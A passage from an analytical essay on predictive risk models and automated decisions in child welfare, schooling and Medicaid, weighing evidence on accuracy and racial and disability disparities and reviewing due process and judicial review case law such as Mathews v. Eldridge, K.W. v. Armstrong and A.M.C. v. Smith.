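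A California study is more informative because it compares a prototype model with Structured Decision Making, the paper questionnaire that many American agencies use. Researchers compared the 7 percent of children whom the model rated most at risk with a group of equal size that the questionnaire rated "very high risk".

| What happened later | Model's highest-risk group | Questionnaire's highest-risk group |
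|---|---|---|
| Placed in foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Three more referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |
| A substantiated allegation of abuse | 33.0% | 12.8% |

The model did better in every row. The Allegheny tool's developers helped run the comparison, and their models are built to predict events like placement in foster care, so the top row makes the model look somewhat better than it is. The bottom row is harder to dismiss because an investigator had to find that abuse took place, but two-thirds of the children in the model's highest-risk group had no such finding. California abandoned the proposal to adopt the model despite its better results.

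Better ranking helps children only if it changes what the agency does. The county's main evaluation, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023), compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the tool arrived with about 20,000 reported after the county overhauled it in October 2019. It adjusted for differences between the two groups, such as age and earlier reports. It also tracked the abuse reports that the tool never scores, to see what would have changed without the tool.

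The county investigated about 2 percentage points more of the scored reports than before, and nearly all of the increase came from children with the highest scores. The share of those investigations that led to an open case fell by 8 points, although one would expect them to find more families in need of services. The share fell similarly among the abuse reports, so the county's other policy changes probably explain much of the drop.

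Removals within 180 days of an investigation fell by 2.7 points, and by 1.5 points among the abuse reports. A rough subtraction leaves 1.2 points that the tool might explain. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate the tool's effect from that of the policies introduced with it, or say what would have happened without Covid-19, which closed schools in the middle of the second period. Their evidence is consistent with a modest improvement and does not support the fear that the tool would send more children into foster care.

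### Race

Critics and defenders of the Allegheny tool have published figures on race that seem to contradict each other. In 2022 a team at Carnegie Mellon University found that from August 2016 to May 2018 the tool scored 32.5 percent of Black children reported for neglect high enough for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8 percent of white children. A second study estimated that if the tool had acted alone and selected a comparable share of calls, it would have picked two-thirds of the Black children and about half of all the others.

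Erin Dalton, the county's director of human services, called the Carnegie Mellon scenario "hypothetical" because staff make the decisions and can overrule the score. County officials also objected to the data. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022) reports that the county told the researchers in April of that year that its own analysts used a different dataset, and sent them a new one eight days later. The researchers repeated their analysis and, according to the Associated Press, reached many of the same conclusions.

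The defenders' main evidence is a 2023 study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, which the county's research review describes. They measured the gap between the shares of Black and white children whom the county investigated, before and after it introduced the tool. For comparison, they used reports that the tool does not score. Among the highest-scoring reports, the gap fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Among investigated families, the gap in removal rates fell from 4.3 points to 1.2.

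The county lists this study among several "independent" ones, but Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool. A year earlier, in an unpublished analysis that the county gave to reporters, the developers had written that the tool had "no statistically significant effect" on the disparity in investigations. The county has also described the evaluation it commissioned more favorably than the evaluators did. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), a summary for the public, states that 100 percent of the racial gap in removals disappeared, though its table does not mark that result as statistically significant. The evaluators, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, wrote that some gaps had narrowed and others had widened, and that the differences had generally shrunk but not disappeared.

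Other research weakly supports the defenders. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found a slight fall in investigations of Black children in Allegheny after the county introduced the tool. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a similar tool, estimated a larger fall, but imprecisely.

Both sides can be right, because they are measuring different things. If the county investigated every report scoring 18 or more and no others, Black and white children with the same score would be treated identically, and the gap the defenders measure would be zero. The gap the critics measure would be as wide as it is now, because more Black children score that high. Whether that remaining gap is an injustice depends on why they score higher. If they face more danger, perhaps because their families are poorer, the model is directing investigators to the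 right homes. If their families have only had more contact with the offices that keep records, the model is treating that contact as a sign of danger. A model trained on removals cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the studies of the tool's effect on decisions do not try to.

*The Accuracy Trap* (Moon, Tamura and Guha, 2026) argues that better prediction can widen a gap between groups when an agency has room for only a few families. In the paper's model, two groups differ in average measured risk by Δ, and each family's score mixes its risk with random noise. The share of signal in the score, ρ, ranges from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect ranking. The agency selects every family whose score exceeds a threshold t. Moon, Tamura and Guha show that the ratio between the two groups' chances of selection grows roughly in proportion to exp(t × ρ × Δ). Scarcity raises t and accuracy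 raises ρ, and because the two multiply, each increases the other's effect.

For example, suppose the two groups' average risk differs by half a standard deviation, as in the simulation by Moon and colleagues, and the agency selects one family in 20. With a perfect ranking, families in the higher-risk group are about 2.9 times as likely to be selected as families in the other group. With a noisy ranking, where ρ is 0.4, they are only 1.5 times as likely, because chance errors in the ranking lead the agency to select more families from the lower-risk group. If the agency could select half of all families, even a perfect ranking would give a ratio of about 1.5.

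The mathematics is sound, but calling the result a trap assumes that the gap in measured risk ought not to count. If one group really needs more help, the noisy ranking wastes places on families who need less. The paper's test on child welfare data is also small, covering 583 families at a Toronto agency. It compared districts of the city rather than racial groups, and reduced accuracy by adding artificial noise to scores that a language model had produced from case notes. The gap did grow as places became scarcer, though the margins of error were wide when places were scarcest. The result does undermine the common assumption that an agency can make its selections more equal just by making its model more accurate.

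### The disability complaint

In autumn 2021 Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to a Pittsburgh hospital because she was refusing her bottle. She recovered, but Allegheny County took her into custody. Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told the couple "The machine has labeled you as high-risk" when they asked how to get her back.

The county maintains that neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees a family's score. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Either more people saw the label than the county says, or somebody was guessing at it. The Hackneys had no way to find out, because the county does not give parents their scores.

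In October 2022 Frank filed a complaint with the US Justice Department, according to Pittsburgh's public radio station, WESA (2023). She also filed or helped with complaints for two other families, involving mental illness and recovery from addiction. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, Frank says the department opened an investigation in February 2023. The investigation examines whether such tools violate the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars state and local governments from discriminating against disabled people.

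The model's inputs give the complaint a factual basis. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union calculated that a family's use of county mental health and other behavioural health services could add up to three points to its score, according to an Associated Press story carried by KTVZ. Three points would raise a score of 15 to 18, the level at which an investigation becomes the default. Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, replied that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or computerised, that leaves out mental health and substance use.

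Her comparison is fair, since a county that replaced the tool with a questionnaire would still be asking about a mother's depression. But it does not answer the complaint, because all of these instruments might discriminate, and removals alone cannot show whether parents who have used psychiatric services put their children in more danger.

The Justice Department declined to discuss the investigation, and its status is unclear. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group that opposes these models, wrote in April 2026 that it had "no idea" whether the inquiry was continuing but doubted it was (NCCPR, 2026). The Hackneys also sued the county, three caseworkers and three supervisors in 2024. A federal judge refused to dismiss the case on March 31, 2026, according to the Pittsburgh television station WPXI (2026). The suit alleges a policy of ending the parental rights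 of people with intellectual disabilities. It concerns what officials did after the hotline call, so a court could decide it without ruling on the tool.

### A national model in Latin America

Allegheny has at least published its evaluations. In 2019 and 2020 the auditing organisation Eticas examined a model that scores 3.9 million children in a Latin American country. Its client received the report in March 2020 and never released it. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes the findings without naming the country. Eticas had publicly criticised the system before it was hired and argues for more paid auditing, but the figures are detailed enough to be judged on their merits.

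The model combines 280 variables from sources that include the census, schools, criminal records and the child protection agency. Each month it produces lists for local children's offices in pilot areas, with alerts for the 5 percent of children who score highest. The score predicts entry into a programme that separates children from their families, although officials presented it as a measure of whether a child's rights were at risk. The auditors tested five possible outcomes and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best, rather than because it most closely matched the harm.

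The model's advertised figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94, which means that a randomly chosen child who was later separated has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who was not 94 times in 100. The measure ignores how rare separation is, so it cannot show how many alerts are false. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put this less exactly, saying that the rarity of separation inflates the figure. At the threshold in use, the model caught 73 percent of the children who were later separated and missed 27 percent.

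The audit does not report how many alerts were right, but we can estimate this from the published numbers. Separation happens to about 3 children in 1,000, or roughly 11,700 of those scored. If the model flags the top 5 percent nationwide, it flags 195,000 children, including about 8,500 of those 11,700. A random list of the same length would include fewer than 600, so the model is far better than chance, but only about 4 in 100 of its alerts would be correct. Nobody has compared it with what local staff would have found without it, which is the comparison a ministry would most need.

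Errors and alerts were more common for some groups of children than for others. Indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others, even though the developers had left indigenous status out of the model. The model classified citizens as high risk 1.62 times as often as foreign children, probably because many migrant children lack the national identity number that links records. Children with a relative who had passed through the child protection agency were almost nine times as likely to be classified as high risk as those without one. Risk scores were also higher for children whose parents had less education and for those in poorer municipalities.

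The auditors also found that the developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children with no information about their parents, from training and testing. The system still scored these children every month, although the tests gave no error rate for them.

### Pupils in Wisconsin, and two abandoned tools

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts twice a year whether each pupil in grades six to nine will graduate on time. The Markup reported in 2023 that the system was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a pupil would not graduate on time. An internal state analysis had found that the false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils.

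If a false alarm leads to extra help, it harms a pupil less than an investigation harms a family. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, also from 2023, Perdomo and colleagues used nearly a decade of records to look for signs of that help. They compared pupils who fell just on either side of the line between two risk labels. Such pupils are almost identical apart from the label, so a difference in graduation rates would suggest that the label had an effect. They found that the system that assigned the labels ranked pupils accurately. It might have raised graduation rates by a few percent, but they could not rule out that it had no effect.

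Researchers also compared the Wisconsin tool's scores with a much cruder method, which directs help according to pupils' school and district without assessing them individually, and found that it could target help just as well. The realistic alternative to the tool was therefore a list of struggling schools, which doesn't label individual children, rather than a teacher's hunch or a paper checklist.

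Illinois used Rapid Safety Feedback, a commercial tool meant to identify children at risk of death or serious injury. The Chicago Tribune reported in 2017 that the tool had given more than 4,100 children a probability of 90 percent or higher. If those probabilities were right, about 3,700 of these children would be expected to die or be seriously injured. Caseworkers could not act on so many alerts. The head of the state's child welfare agency said the tool had failed to predict the worst cases, and the state stopped using it.

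Japan's Children and Families Agency spent about 1 billion yen on software to help child guidance centres decide whether to take a child into temporary custody. Staff entered answers to 91 questions, such as whether the child had injuries, and the software returned a score from 0 to 100. In March 2025 the Yomiuri Shimbun reported that senior staff had reviewed its scores for 100 past cases and found 62 doubtful, many because they were far too low. One child who described a severe beating by her mother scored 2 or 3, apparently because she had no bruises. The reviewers compared the scores with their own judgment, since they could not know what would have happened to each child. The agency considered the review sufficient reason to postpone the software's national introduction.

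## What procedure is owed to the child and the family

The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bars a state from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". When a family sues under this clause, the court first asks whether the state has deprived them of one of these. If it has not, the family loses, however badly the software performed. If it has, the court decides how much procedure the state owed the family. A child whose health insurance stops because of a programming error can easily show a deprivation, but a family that a hotline has flagged for investigation usually cannot.

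### Whether the state has taken anything away

Property, in this sense, includes benefits that a statute promises to everyone who meets its conditions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents sued because the city could stop their welfare payments before giving them a hearing. Some of them received Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then the main American cash benefit for poor families. The Supreme Court required a hearing before the payments stopped, with notice of the reasons, a chance to question hostile witnesses and an impartial decision-maker. The justices worried that a family that eventually won its appeal might have nothing to live on while it waited.

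Due process also applies to schooling. *Goss v. Lopez* (1975) concerned pupils whom public schools in Columbus, Ohio, had suspended for up to ten days without a hearing. One of them, Dwight Lopez, said he had only been a bystander when other pupils damaged a lunchroom. The Court held, by five votes to four, that because Ohio had chosen to offer every child a free education, the state could not withdraw it without fair procedure, even for a few days. The school need only tell the pupil what the accusation is and, if the pupil denies it, explain the evidence and listen to the pupil's side. An informal conversation can be enough. But a principal who suspends a pupil because software has counted too many infractions could not meet even this standard without being able to find out which infractions it counted.

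Parents' custody of their children is a form of liberty. *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982) concerned a New York law that let a court permanently end parents' rights if the evidence against them was even slightly stronger than the evidence for them. The Supreme Court required "clear and convincing" evidence instead. It reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides, and that wrongly destroying a family is worse than wrongly keeping a child in foster care longer. A county makes the same kind of choice when it sets the score at which a model flags a child, but no judge has to approve that score.

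A risk score takes away neither custody nor a benefit, and usually nobody outside the agency sees it. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had sent shopkeepers a leaflet that named a man as an active shoplifter, although no court had convicted him. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not deprive him of liberty or property. A score shown to a hotline worker is therefore unlikely to count as such a deprivation. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the right to family integrity does not include a right to be free from child abuse investigations. A caseworker may still need consent or a warrant to search the home, but that rule does not entitle a mother to see the score that led to the visit.

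Due process may require more if the state attaches a legal consequence to the record. California kept a couple called Humphries on its child abuse index after a court had declared them innocent, and gave them no effective way to get off it. Licensing agencies consulted the index when deciding who could work with children. In 2009 a federal appeals court held that this combination violated due process. The Supreme Court later reviewed only a separate question about the county's liability. On the appeals court's reasoning, a parent would have a much better claim if a county shared risk scores with the agency that licenses childminders.

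An internal calculation can also count if officials have to follow it. In Idaho, Medicaid pays for help at home for adults with developmental disabilities. An assessor recorded what each person needed, and software turned the answers into an annual budget. In July 2011 the state changed the software. The starting figure for every calculation fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75. The new version also adjusted the budget for where the person lived and no longer counted whether they needed help to move around. Many people's budgets fell, some by as much as 40 percent, according to National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

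In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the state's argument that a lower budget took nothing from people whose services continued under the current year's plan. Staff could not approve a plan that cost more than the calculated budget, so a lower figure already removed the right to the same services next year. The state also argued that people could appeal, but the court ruled that this did not justify withholding its reasons, because people needed to know them in order to appeal.

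A hotline worker, unlike Idaho's staff, may usually disregard a score of 9. Even if a county required workers to follow the score, Maya's mother would still have to persuade a court that the investigation itself took away something the Constitution protects.

### How much procedure, and at what cost

Courts usually decide how much procedure is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his federal disability benefits on the basis of written medical evidence, and would get a hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court weighed three factors:

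1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly take it away, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce that risk;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Eldridge lost because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on poverty, and because the justices thought that officials could judge medical reports on paper more reliably than accusations about someone's conduct.

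The test can be worked through with numbers. Suppose a state's software decides to stop 10,000 children's benefits in a year, and 8 percent of those decisions, or 800, are wrong. If staff checked every case before the payment stopped, at $30 per check, and caught 75 percent of the errors, the state would spend $300,000 to prevent 600 wrongful losses, or $500 for each loss prevented. In general, if a check costs c, a share e of the decisions is wrong, and the checks catch a share d of the wrong ones, preventing one wrongful loss costs c ÷ (e × d).

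| Checks | Total cost | Wrongful losses prevented | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 cases, 8% of them wrong | $300,000 | 600 | $500 |
| All 10,000 cases, 1% of them wrong | $300,000 | 75 | $4,000 |
| Only 2,000 doubtful cases, with 600 of the 800 errors among them | $60,000 | 450 | $133 |

Checking only doubtful cases means fewer checks, but it leaves the 200 wrongly treated children outside that group with none. The state would also need a way to tell which cases are doubtful.

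Whether the $500 is worth spending depends on how much a wrongful loss would harm the child. It is a lot to spend to preserve one month of a family's $40 supplement, but very little to keep a diabetic child insured. The figure also omits later savings, such as those from fewer appeals and emergency hospital visits, and the money the state would lose if checkers wrongly restored some benefits. The average also doesn't show which families bear the errors. If most of the 800 children have parents who read little English, the case for a check is stronger than the average suggests, but *Mathews* directs courts to consider the general run of cases rather than the exceptions.

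The calculation also gives no value to being heard. In *Carey v. Piphus* (1978), schools in Chicago had suspended two pupils without proper procedure. The Supreme Court held that the pupils could recover nominal damages of no more than a dollar even if the schools had been right to suspend them, because they had a right to a fair procedure regardless of the result.

The arithmetic also treats each mistake as separate, but software tends to repeat the same mistake. If a single line of code causes 700 of the 800 errors, checking a random sample of 200 cases would cost $6,000 and should turn up about 14 of those 700. A programmer could then correct the line, which would help far more children than the 14 in the sample.

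All of this assumes that the state knows its error rate. Appeals are a poor guide to that rate, because people appeal when they have reason to think they will win. In *Mathews*, the two sides' figures for how often the agency reversed its decisions ranged from 3.3 percent to 58.6 percent, depending on which cases they counted. In Idaho, staff who reconsidered budgets the software had set raised 62 percent of them, yet state officials estimated that the software gave only 10 to 15 percent of participants too little.

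### Idaho: reasons, help and a faulty tool

Those Idaho figures come from a second ruling, *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho examined how the state had built its budget tool. Staff had started with 3,512 records and discarded well over a third as plainly wrong. One remaining record gave a participant a budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original set. The state knew that it should recalibrate the tool every year but had not done so, and it had never checked how many people received too little. It had also abolished the reconsideration process in which staff had raised so many budgets.

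The judge held that the tool was so unreliable that using it violated due process. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve it and test it regularly, but said he was not demanding perfection.

The state also had to explain each cut. Its original notices had given only the new amount. By 2016 it had proposed a form on which the assessor could tick a box to show that a person's abilities had changed. The judge rejected the form because an assessor could tick the box on the basis of someone else's account without explaining what that account said. A participant assessed as no longer needing help with dressing, for example, would not know whose account to dispute or what it said.

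Reasons are of limited use to people who cannot read them, whether they are children or, like the plaintiffs, adults. The state expected relatives, guardians and service coordinators to help with appeals, but 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative, and coordinators were not specifically paid for that work. The judge ordered the state to make sure that a competent person had agreed to help each participant before it confirmed a cut. Few agencies make sure that a child has such help when the parents cannot manage an appeal.

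The state had called its reasons for the cuts trade secrets, according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a summary by the organisation that represented the plaintiffs. It later agreed in a partial settlement to let participants and the public inspect and copy its methods and data, with personal details removed. The assessors' scoring booklet was harder to disclose because a publisher owned the copyright and feared losing sales. The judge weighed this possible loss under *Mathews* and found that the risk of uncorrected errors mattered more. Participants would be able to use the relevant pages at a hearing, with a court order limiting further use if necessary.

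### Houston: a score that nobody could check

Houston's public school district used scores from a private company, SAS, in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective. It did not know the formula for the scores and did not verify them. SAS would not give its source code to the district or the teachers.

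Teachers could not work out their own scores from the information they had. Even their expert, who had seen far more of the code than a teacher could, was unable to reproduce the scores. If a teacher found a mistake, the district would not promptly correct it. The district explained that it would have to pay for a new analysis of every teacher, which could change everyone else's score.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over urine tests that could not be repeated because the laboratory had destroyed the samples. Judge Stephen Smith concluded that teachers likewise needed an opportunity to test the accuracy of their scores. He did not order SAS to reveal anything. He wrote that a public body that makes such serious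 decisions with a secret algorithm must drop the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

A common argument for secrecy in children's services is that the county promised a vendor not to disclose a formula. If that promise is binding, then on Smith's reasoning the county has to stop using the formula for decisions that require due process.

Smith only refused to dismiss the claim about procedure, a narrower ruling than campaigners sometimes suggest. The parties settled in October 2017 (Loewus, 2017, *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*). The American Federation of Teachers said the settlement would in practice stop the district from firing teachers based on the scores, because it had no contractor able or willing to meet the constitutional standard.

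Smith also rejected the teachers' argument that the scores were an irrational measure of good teaching. He held that governments may use "blunt tools" as long as the tools have some reasonable connection to a legitimate aim. So the teachers had a right to check whether the company had calculated their scores correctly, but no right to a score that measured teaching well. If other courts apply the same distinction to models that score families, a county could satisfy due process with a correctly calculated score that predicts the wrong thing.

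### Tennessee: children dropped from Medicaid

The consulting firm Deloitte built software for Tennessee that applies the rules of TennCare, the state's Medicaid programme, rather than making predictions, and can decide cases without human involvement. TennCare covers about 1.7 million people. When it moved its records into the new system in 2019, it merged DiJuana Davis's family with another that had the same case number in the old system. It then sent her letters to the wrong address. She never received them and so did not answer, and the system ended coverage for her and her five children. Davis found out three days later when she phoned the call centre, and she had to miss an operation that TennCare had already approved.

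In August 2024, after a trial in *A.M.C. v. Smith*, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee found that TennCare had violated due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. TennCare had argued that its software was designed to consider every category of eligibility, and that bad data and staff errors were a separate issue. The judge replied that errors by the software and the staff were TennCare's own.

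Several holdings concern notice. TennCare told people in its letters that it had examined their facts and considered different kinds of coverage. This was untrue for some disability categories, which the software could not reliably assess. Until December 2022, the letters cited a 95-page set of regulations to support each decision. The judge held that TennCare had to cite the specific rule it had applied, even if it also explained the decision in plain English. TennCare also had to tell people that they could appeal late for good cause and that there was a 90-day period in which they could still send missing documents. It said it had left this information out because people might otherwise delay. The plaintiffs did not establish that each letter must explain why a person fell outside every one of more than 40 categories.

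TennCare also closed appeals that it thought did not raise a "valid factual dispute". A mother named Turner had told TennCare that she never received its request for information, and that if she, her husband and one child were eligible, her other two children must be too. TennCare closed the two children's appeals without a hearing, relying on an earlier ruling that someone who objects only to a general policy has no right to an individual hearing. The judge pointed out that Turner was saying TennCare had misapplied the rules to her children, not objecting to a policy.

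The ruling involved no dispute over trade secrets, since the eligibility rules were public. That had not helped Davis or Turner, because neither could see how the software had applied the rules. After the ruling, the judge ordered the two sides to try mediation before the court decided on a remedy, according to Tennessee Justice Center's *A.M.C. v. Smith, Middle District of Tennessee*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the lawsuit.

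### The 2023 renewal error

A much larger mistake came to light in 2023. During the Covid-19 emergency, states had kept almost everyone enrolled in Medicaid. From April 2023 they could remove people again, but they first had to check their existing data to see whether each person still qualified. Anyone who did was entitled to automatic renewal, without filling in a form.

Many states' systems checked the household as a whole instead. Medicaid's income limits are usually higher for children than for parents, so a child often still qualified when a parent no longer did. If the system could not renew the parent's coverage, it sent the whole family a form. If nobody returned the form, the child lost coverage as well, even though the state's data showed the child was eligible. In September 2023 the federal Medicaid agency announced that 29 states and the District of Columbia had this problem.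 It said nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would regain their coverage.

Notice and a hearing would have helped few of the families whose children lost coverage because a parent had not returned a form. A letter would have accurately given the missing form as the reason, and most parents would have blamed themselves. To see the state's mistake, they would have needed to know that federal law did not require a form for the child. The federal agency could require the states to restore coverage and correct their systems, whereas families would have needed a very large number of separate appeals to get the same result.

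### Academic judgments and special education

Courts require much less procedure when a school judges academic performance. In *Board of Curators of the University of Missouri v. Horowitz* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a medical student dismissed in her final year for poor clinical work had no right to a hearing. The faculty had warned her that they were dissatisfied and had decided carefully, partly by asking seven doctors to observe and assess her. The justices thought a hearing was a good way to find out whether a pupil started a fight but a poor way to evaluate someone's skill as a doctor.

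This reasoning applies poorly to software, because the justices deferred to teachers who had observed the student and used their expertise. A program that estimates a pupil's grade from earlier results does so without observing the pupil's work. A mistake in its data is also the kind of factual error that a hearing can correct. The experts who designed the program never assessed the pupil, though a school could still point to their expertise.

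In special education, Congress has given families far more procedural protection than the Constitution requires. Under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a team that includes the parents and teachers writes an individual plan for the child, who attends the meeting where appropriate. The act forbids schools to rely on a single measure alone to decide whether a child has a disability or what programme the child needs, so a school could not decide either question solely on an algorithm's score. When a school proposes or refuses a change, it must explain why, list the assessments and records it relied on, and describe the other options it rejected. Parents who disagree can ask for a hearing before an impartial officer, and the child generally stays in the current placement until the dispute ends.

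Families use due process hearings in special education. The Texas Education Agency's *Special Education Due Process Hearings 2017* lists decisions on evaluation, behaviour and placement. But the hearings are demanding, and since *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) the side that requests a hearing has generally had to prove its case.

*Deal v. Hamilton County Board of Education* (2004) is also relevant to schools that use software to draft plans. A Tennessee district had effectively decided against a particular therapy for an autistic boy before it met his parents. A federal appeals court held that the district had denied the parents meaningful participation, even though they had attended and spoken at the meetings. A school may bring a software-written draft to a meeting, but it makes the same mistake as the Tennessee district if its staff will not change the draft.

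### Who speaks for the child

In most benefit cases, the parent and child want the same thing, as Davis and her five children did, but in child protection cases they may not. Under *Santosky*, until the state proves the parents unfit, courts should assume that parent and child share an interest in avoiding a wrongful separation. This assumption protects children from officials who claim to speak for them too early, but it protects a child less well if the child is in danger at home and cannot say so.

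In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a conflict between children and parents who wanted to place them in state mental hospitals. The Court trusted parents to act in their children's interests in most cases, but required a neutral person to examine whether each child needed to be admitted. That person could be a doctor at the hospital, and the child had no right to a formal hearing beforehand.

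In neglect proceedings, federal funding rules require states to appoint a lawyer or a volunteer for the child, or both. Some states require a child's lawyer to argue for what the child wants, while others require the lawyer to argue for what the lawyer thinks is best. Access to a risk score could divide the family further. Maya's representative might want to see the psychiatric records that raised the score, while Maya's mother might want them kept private.

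If the hotline wrongly dismisses a report, the child has no due process claim under the US Constitution. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), a Wisconsin county had received repeated reports that a father was beating his young son, but left the boy with him. The father then beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held that the county had not violated due process, because the clause restrains what the state does to people and generally does not oblige it to protect them from each other. A parent who loses custody because of a model's false positive, by contrast, can demand fair procedure.

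Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, adopted in 1989, gives any child who is capable of forming views the right to express them in all matters affecting the child. Adults must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity, but they do not have to follow them. The child must also have an opportunity to be heard in judicial and administrative proceedings, directly or through a representative.

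The United States has signed the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child but never ratified it, so Article 12, on the child's right to be heard, does not bind American agencies. Every other UN member state is a party, although the convention's force in domestic courts varies. In 2024, Scotland made it unlawful for public authorities to act incompatibly with the convention when they use powers the Scottish Parliament gave them.

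Under Article 12, it is a weakness of predictive models that they can leave out the child's own views, a problem that gets little attention in American due process. Maya's score is based on records about the adults around her and includes nothing she would say if asked. An agency could comply with the article by sending someone to talk to her before making an important decision, but complying would be harder if a low score closed the case before anyone had spoken to her.

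### Existing law, or a duty to test

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing American law can accommodate machine learning. On their account, courts applying *Mathews* consider accuracy and cost, and a well-designed algorithm may do better than officials on both. An agency can measure the algorithm's errors on past cases that the developers did not use to build it. People can still challenge the facts about themselves that the algorithm uses, and outside experts can examine its design.

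The cases support part of this view. The judges in Idaho, Houston and Tennessee needed no new constitutional doctrine because they could rely on precedents about welfare payments, utility bills and urine samples. But the plaintiffs in all three cases had the support of a union or specialist lawyers. The Idaho litigation had lasted more than four years by the 2016 ruling, when the judge awarded $400,234.26 in interim legal fees. Davis's children lost their insurance in 2019. The Tennessee suit began in 2020, according to Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Federal Judge in Tennessee Sides with Individuals Terminated from Medicaid* (2024), and the judge ruled about five years after the system made its mistake.

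In *Challenging the Machine*, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommend designing systems for contestability from the start, so that people can challenge decisions effectively. They recommend that agencies tell the public before adopting a system and tell each person when it has affected their case. They also say that developers should be able to reproduce a decision later from the same information, and that agencies should be ready to abandon a system that people cannot effectively challenge. A chatbot that writes a different summary of the same file each time could fail the reproducibility requirement. If the agency did not save the original summary, a parent could not show what it had left out.

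Contesting a decision still depends on someone noticing a mistake. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) want agencies to find mistakes themselves, and argue that *Mathews* already implies a duty to test. Unless someone measures the risk of error, a court cannot weigh it and an agency cannot tell whether its software or its staff make more mistakes. They think an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it probably violates due process. They cite a Michigan system that accused nearly 40,000 people of unemployment fraud and was wrong 93 percent of the time. But they also note that in 2023 nearly half of food assistance denials were improper or came without adequate notice, so returning every decision to overworked staff would not solve the problem.

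The two positions are close, because Coglianese and Lehr's defence of algorithms works only if agencies measure accuracy, and Ho and colleagues would make them do it. They disagree about what happens if an agency never tests its system and nobody sues. The 2023 renewal error is a strong argument for a duty to test, since most of the affected families could not have known they had grounds for a challenge. The 2016 Idaho ruling is the closest legal precedent, because the judge ordered regular testing as a remedy for a due process violation. But it is a single trial court's decision about an unusually bad tool, and Smith's ruling in Houston supports the opposite view on whether a score must measure the right thing.

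Testing could not replace individual hearings. If TennCare had proved that its software was right 99 percent of the time, Turner's two children would still have needed someone to review their case. An agency with good test results might also be tempted to offer fewer hearings, and it could cite *Mathews* in support, as the $4,000 row in the table shows.

The duty would also be easier to carry out for benefits than for child protection. An auditor can take 500 cancelled Medicaid cases, apply the published rules by hand and count the mistakes, but can't check 500 hotline scores this way, because no rule determines what Maya's score should have been and later removals are only a stand-in for harm. Her mother would also find it hard to get a court to order the test on due process grounds, since an investigation alone does not usually take away anything the Constitution protects.

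## How courts review automated grades, school places and benefits

A family can have notice, a hearing and an impartial official, as the American due process cases required, and still receive a decision that the agency had no power to make. In judicial review, a court can set a decision aside for that reason and for several others that do not depend on the hearing. The English classification of these grounds works well for automated decisions, and courts elsewhere apply similar tests under other names. American federal courts, for example, set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

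When a court finds a decision unlawful, it usually cancels the decision and sends it back to the agency, which may reach the same result again if it does so lawfully.

### The grounds, applied to a school transport program

Suppose a statute requires a council to give free transport to every child who lives more than three miles' walk from school, and lets it choose whether to help other children. The council uses a program to decide applications.

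If the program turns down families who owe the council money, the council has acted outside its power, or *ultra vires*. The statute makes distance the only condition, so no official could lawfully have refused a child over a debt, and the council gains no extra power by automating the refusal. A hearing would not help the parents, because the official would only confirm that they owe the money.

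Children who live nearer depend on the council's discretion. The council may adopt a policy for them, such as a cut-off of two miles, but it may not apply the policy so rigidly that it never considers an exception. Lawyers call that fettering discretion. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1970), Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many applications may need something close to a rule, as long as it is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". A girl who lives 1.8 miles away and wears a leg brace has a reason to ask for an exception, but the online form has no box for it. The council could let an official read such cases and overrule the program. Statutes in some countries instead allow automation only for decisions that involve no discretion.

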